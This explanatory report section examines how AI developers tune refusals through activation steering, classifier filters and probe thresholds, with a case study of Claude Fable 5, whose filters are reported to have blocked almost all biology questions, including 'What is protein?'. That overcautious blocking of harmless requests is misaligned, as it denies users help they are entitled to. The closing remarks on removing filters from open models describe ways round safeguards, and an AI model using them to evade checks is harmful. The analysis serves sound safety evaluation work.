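Activation steering changes refusal more directly, by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. The developer gets the vector by comparing activations for refusals and compliant answers, and can adjust its strength much like a threshold, but it affects every request, including harmless ones. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B. A refusal vector cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless prompts fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. Most of the lost answers became partial ones, and outright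 refusals rose from about 5% to 12%. Optimising the vector to leave activations on harmless prompts nearly unchanged raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose to 27.5%, which reversed almost three-quarters of the safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the optimised vector reversed half of the safety gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers. The optimised vector also has to be recomputed for each new intervention.

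### Filters around the model

A filter is a classifier that runs alongside the model and blocks requests or responses that score above a cut-off. Because it only blocks, it can raise H but can't undo the model's own refusals. If the model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and a filter independently blocks 0.4%, B is about 0.9%.

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its jailbreak filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters caused 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, but the same increase across a million conversations would mean 3,800 more refusals. The filters also raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

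*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that needed a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier judging each exchange. A linear probe checks everything, and a combination of the probe and an external classifier, which takes more computing power, checks what the first stage flags. In the first week after deployment, the system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That is an upper limit on mistaken refusals, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 isn't an exact measure of improvement, because the paper and its predecessor measured different things.

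An invented example shows why two stages help. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, and the second confirms 1% of the flagged harmless requests and 97% of the flagged harmful ones. Then B is 0.05% and H is 96%, although the more compute-intensive second stage checks only about one request in twenty. The first cut-off can be low because the second stage rechecks every flagged request, but it never sees the harmful requests that the first stage misses.

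*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone classifies requests that score outside the thresholds, and a prompted language model classifies those that score between them. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model and uses more compute. Google's team measured false positives both on harmless prompts likely to trigger the probe and on random traffic, which helps because the false positive rate on one doesn't predict the rate on the other.

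### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how a filter with a low average trigger rate can still block nearly everything in one subject. Anthropic considered the underlying model too capable in cybersecurity and biology to release without restrictions. It added classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. When a classifier triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

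That figure counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per request. If every session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a 5% rate per session would mean that about 0.5% of requests triggered it. The 5% figure also includes sessions that were rightly flagged.

Whether these cases count as refusals depends on a setting. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged request or hand it to Opus 4.8. A developer measuring B by the usual definition would find a much lower rate with the second setting at the same cut-off. The handover also changes how bad a mistake is. With the earlier 50-to-1 costs, the cost rule refuses above a 2% chance of harm. If a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, and the weaker model's answer does no harm, the threshold falls to 0.4%, which gives some support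 to a stricter cut-off.

Users quickly noticed how strict the safeguards were. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the question went to the weaker model. In July, NDTV Profit (2026) reported complaints about the handling of questions on how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, on mitochondria and on open problems in cancer research. The notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

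Screenshots can't establish a rate, but Anthropic confirmed the pattern in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), explaining that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The average of under 5% was therefore compatible with a rate close to 100% for biology students. As a safety margin, the cut-off also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier for other uses.

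The August update reduced biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Unlike raising the cut-off alone, improving the classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from worsening H.

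Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code in another. These measures differ because interventions include requests that the filter was right to stop. The company also now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which it previously blocked. How much of the reduction in interventions came from this policy change is unknown, but if 40 of every 100 interventions had been for that kind of work, the change would account for two-thirds of the reduction and better classification for the rest.

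The meaning of the biology figure changed in a similar way between announcements. In August, the 85% referred to all biology-related handovers. In September, Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Calculating B for either subject requires the number of harmless requests and the number blocked, and neither announcement gives them.

Some professional work still triggers the filters, including penetration testing, exploit writing, and life sciences research and development. Anthropic offers vetted professionals the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Their requests are less likely to be harmful even before the classifier scores them, so the cost rule supports a higher cut-off for this group. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity handovers are less frequent on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. On Opus 5, a probe checks every request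 and a second model judges the ones it flags.

### Thresholds compared with retraining

Changing a cut-off takes far less computation than retraining. Jain and colleagues needed only the first token's probabilities for each test request to compare settings. A developer who stores those probabilities can try nine thresholds for each of five categories, or 45 settings, without generating any full responses. By comparison, finding a new mix of training examples takes about five training runs for each new target. A developer can also reverse a bad cut-off within minutes.

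Thresholds work best for controlling categories separately when each category has its own score. With a single score, lowering the cut-off for weapons also makes the system stricter about cookery, unless something else identifies the topic. A filter allows separate control if it has a classifier for each subject, as Fable 5 does. By contrast, changing the share of refusals in one category of training examples can also change how often the model refuses in other categories.

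The limit on what a threshold can achieve comes from the score. A standard measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. RISA's probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, which sounds close to perfect. But suppose that scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. H at each cap on B would then be:

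| AUROC | H at B = 5% | H at B = 1% | H at B = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Reaching H = 95% at B = 1% would require an AUROC of about 0.9975. Real scores rarely follow this pattern exactly, and RISA's harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious, so separation would probably be better in ordinary traffic. Even so, a score with a high AUROC can fall short of the target H when B is capped at a low value.

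Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better score or a better model reduces both. When Jain and colleagues added contrast examples to a model without refusal tokens, refusals of harmless contrast requests fell from 31.8% to 18.2%, while refusals of unsafe requests stayed at 99.2%. Retraining the classifier can have the same effect and takes fewer resources than retraining the main model. RISA's probes needed only 1,188 labelled prompts, and half of them gave most of the benefit.

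Thresholds also protect a service only if its operator controls the software. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter or turn off the refuse token, whereas refusals learned in training stay in the model unless someone trains or steers them out. Scores shift whenever the model changes, so the developer has to collect new calibration scores and choose the threshold again after every retraining.
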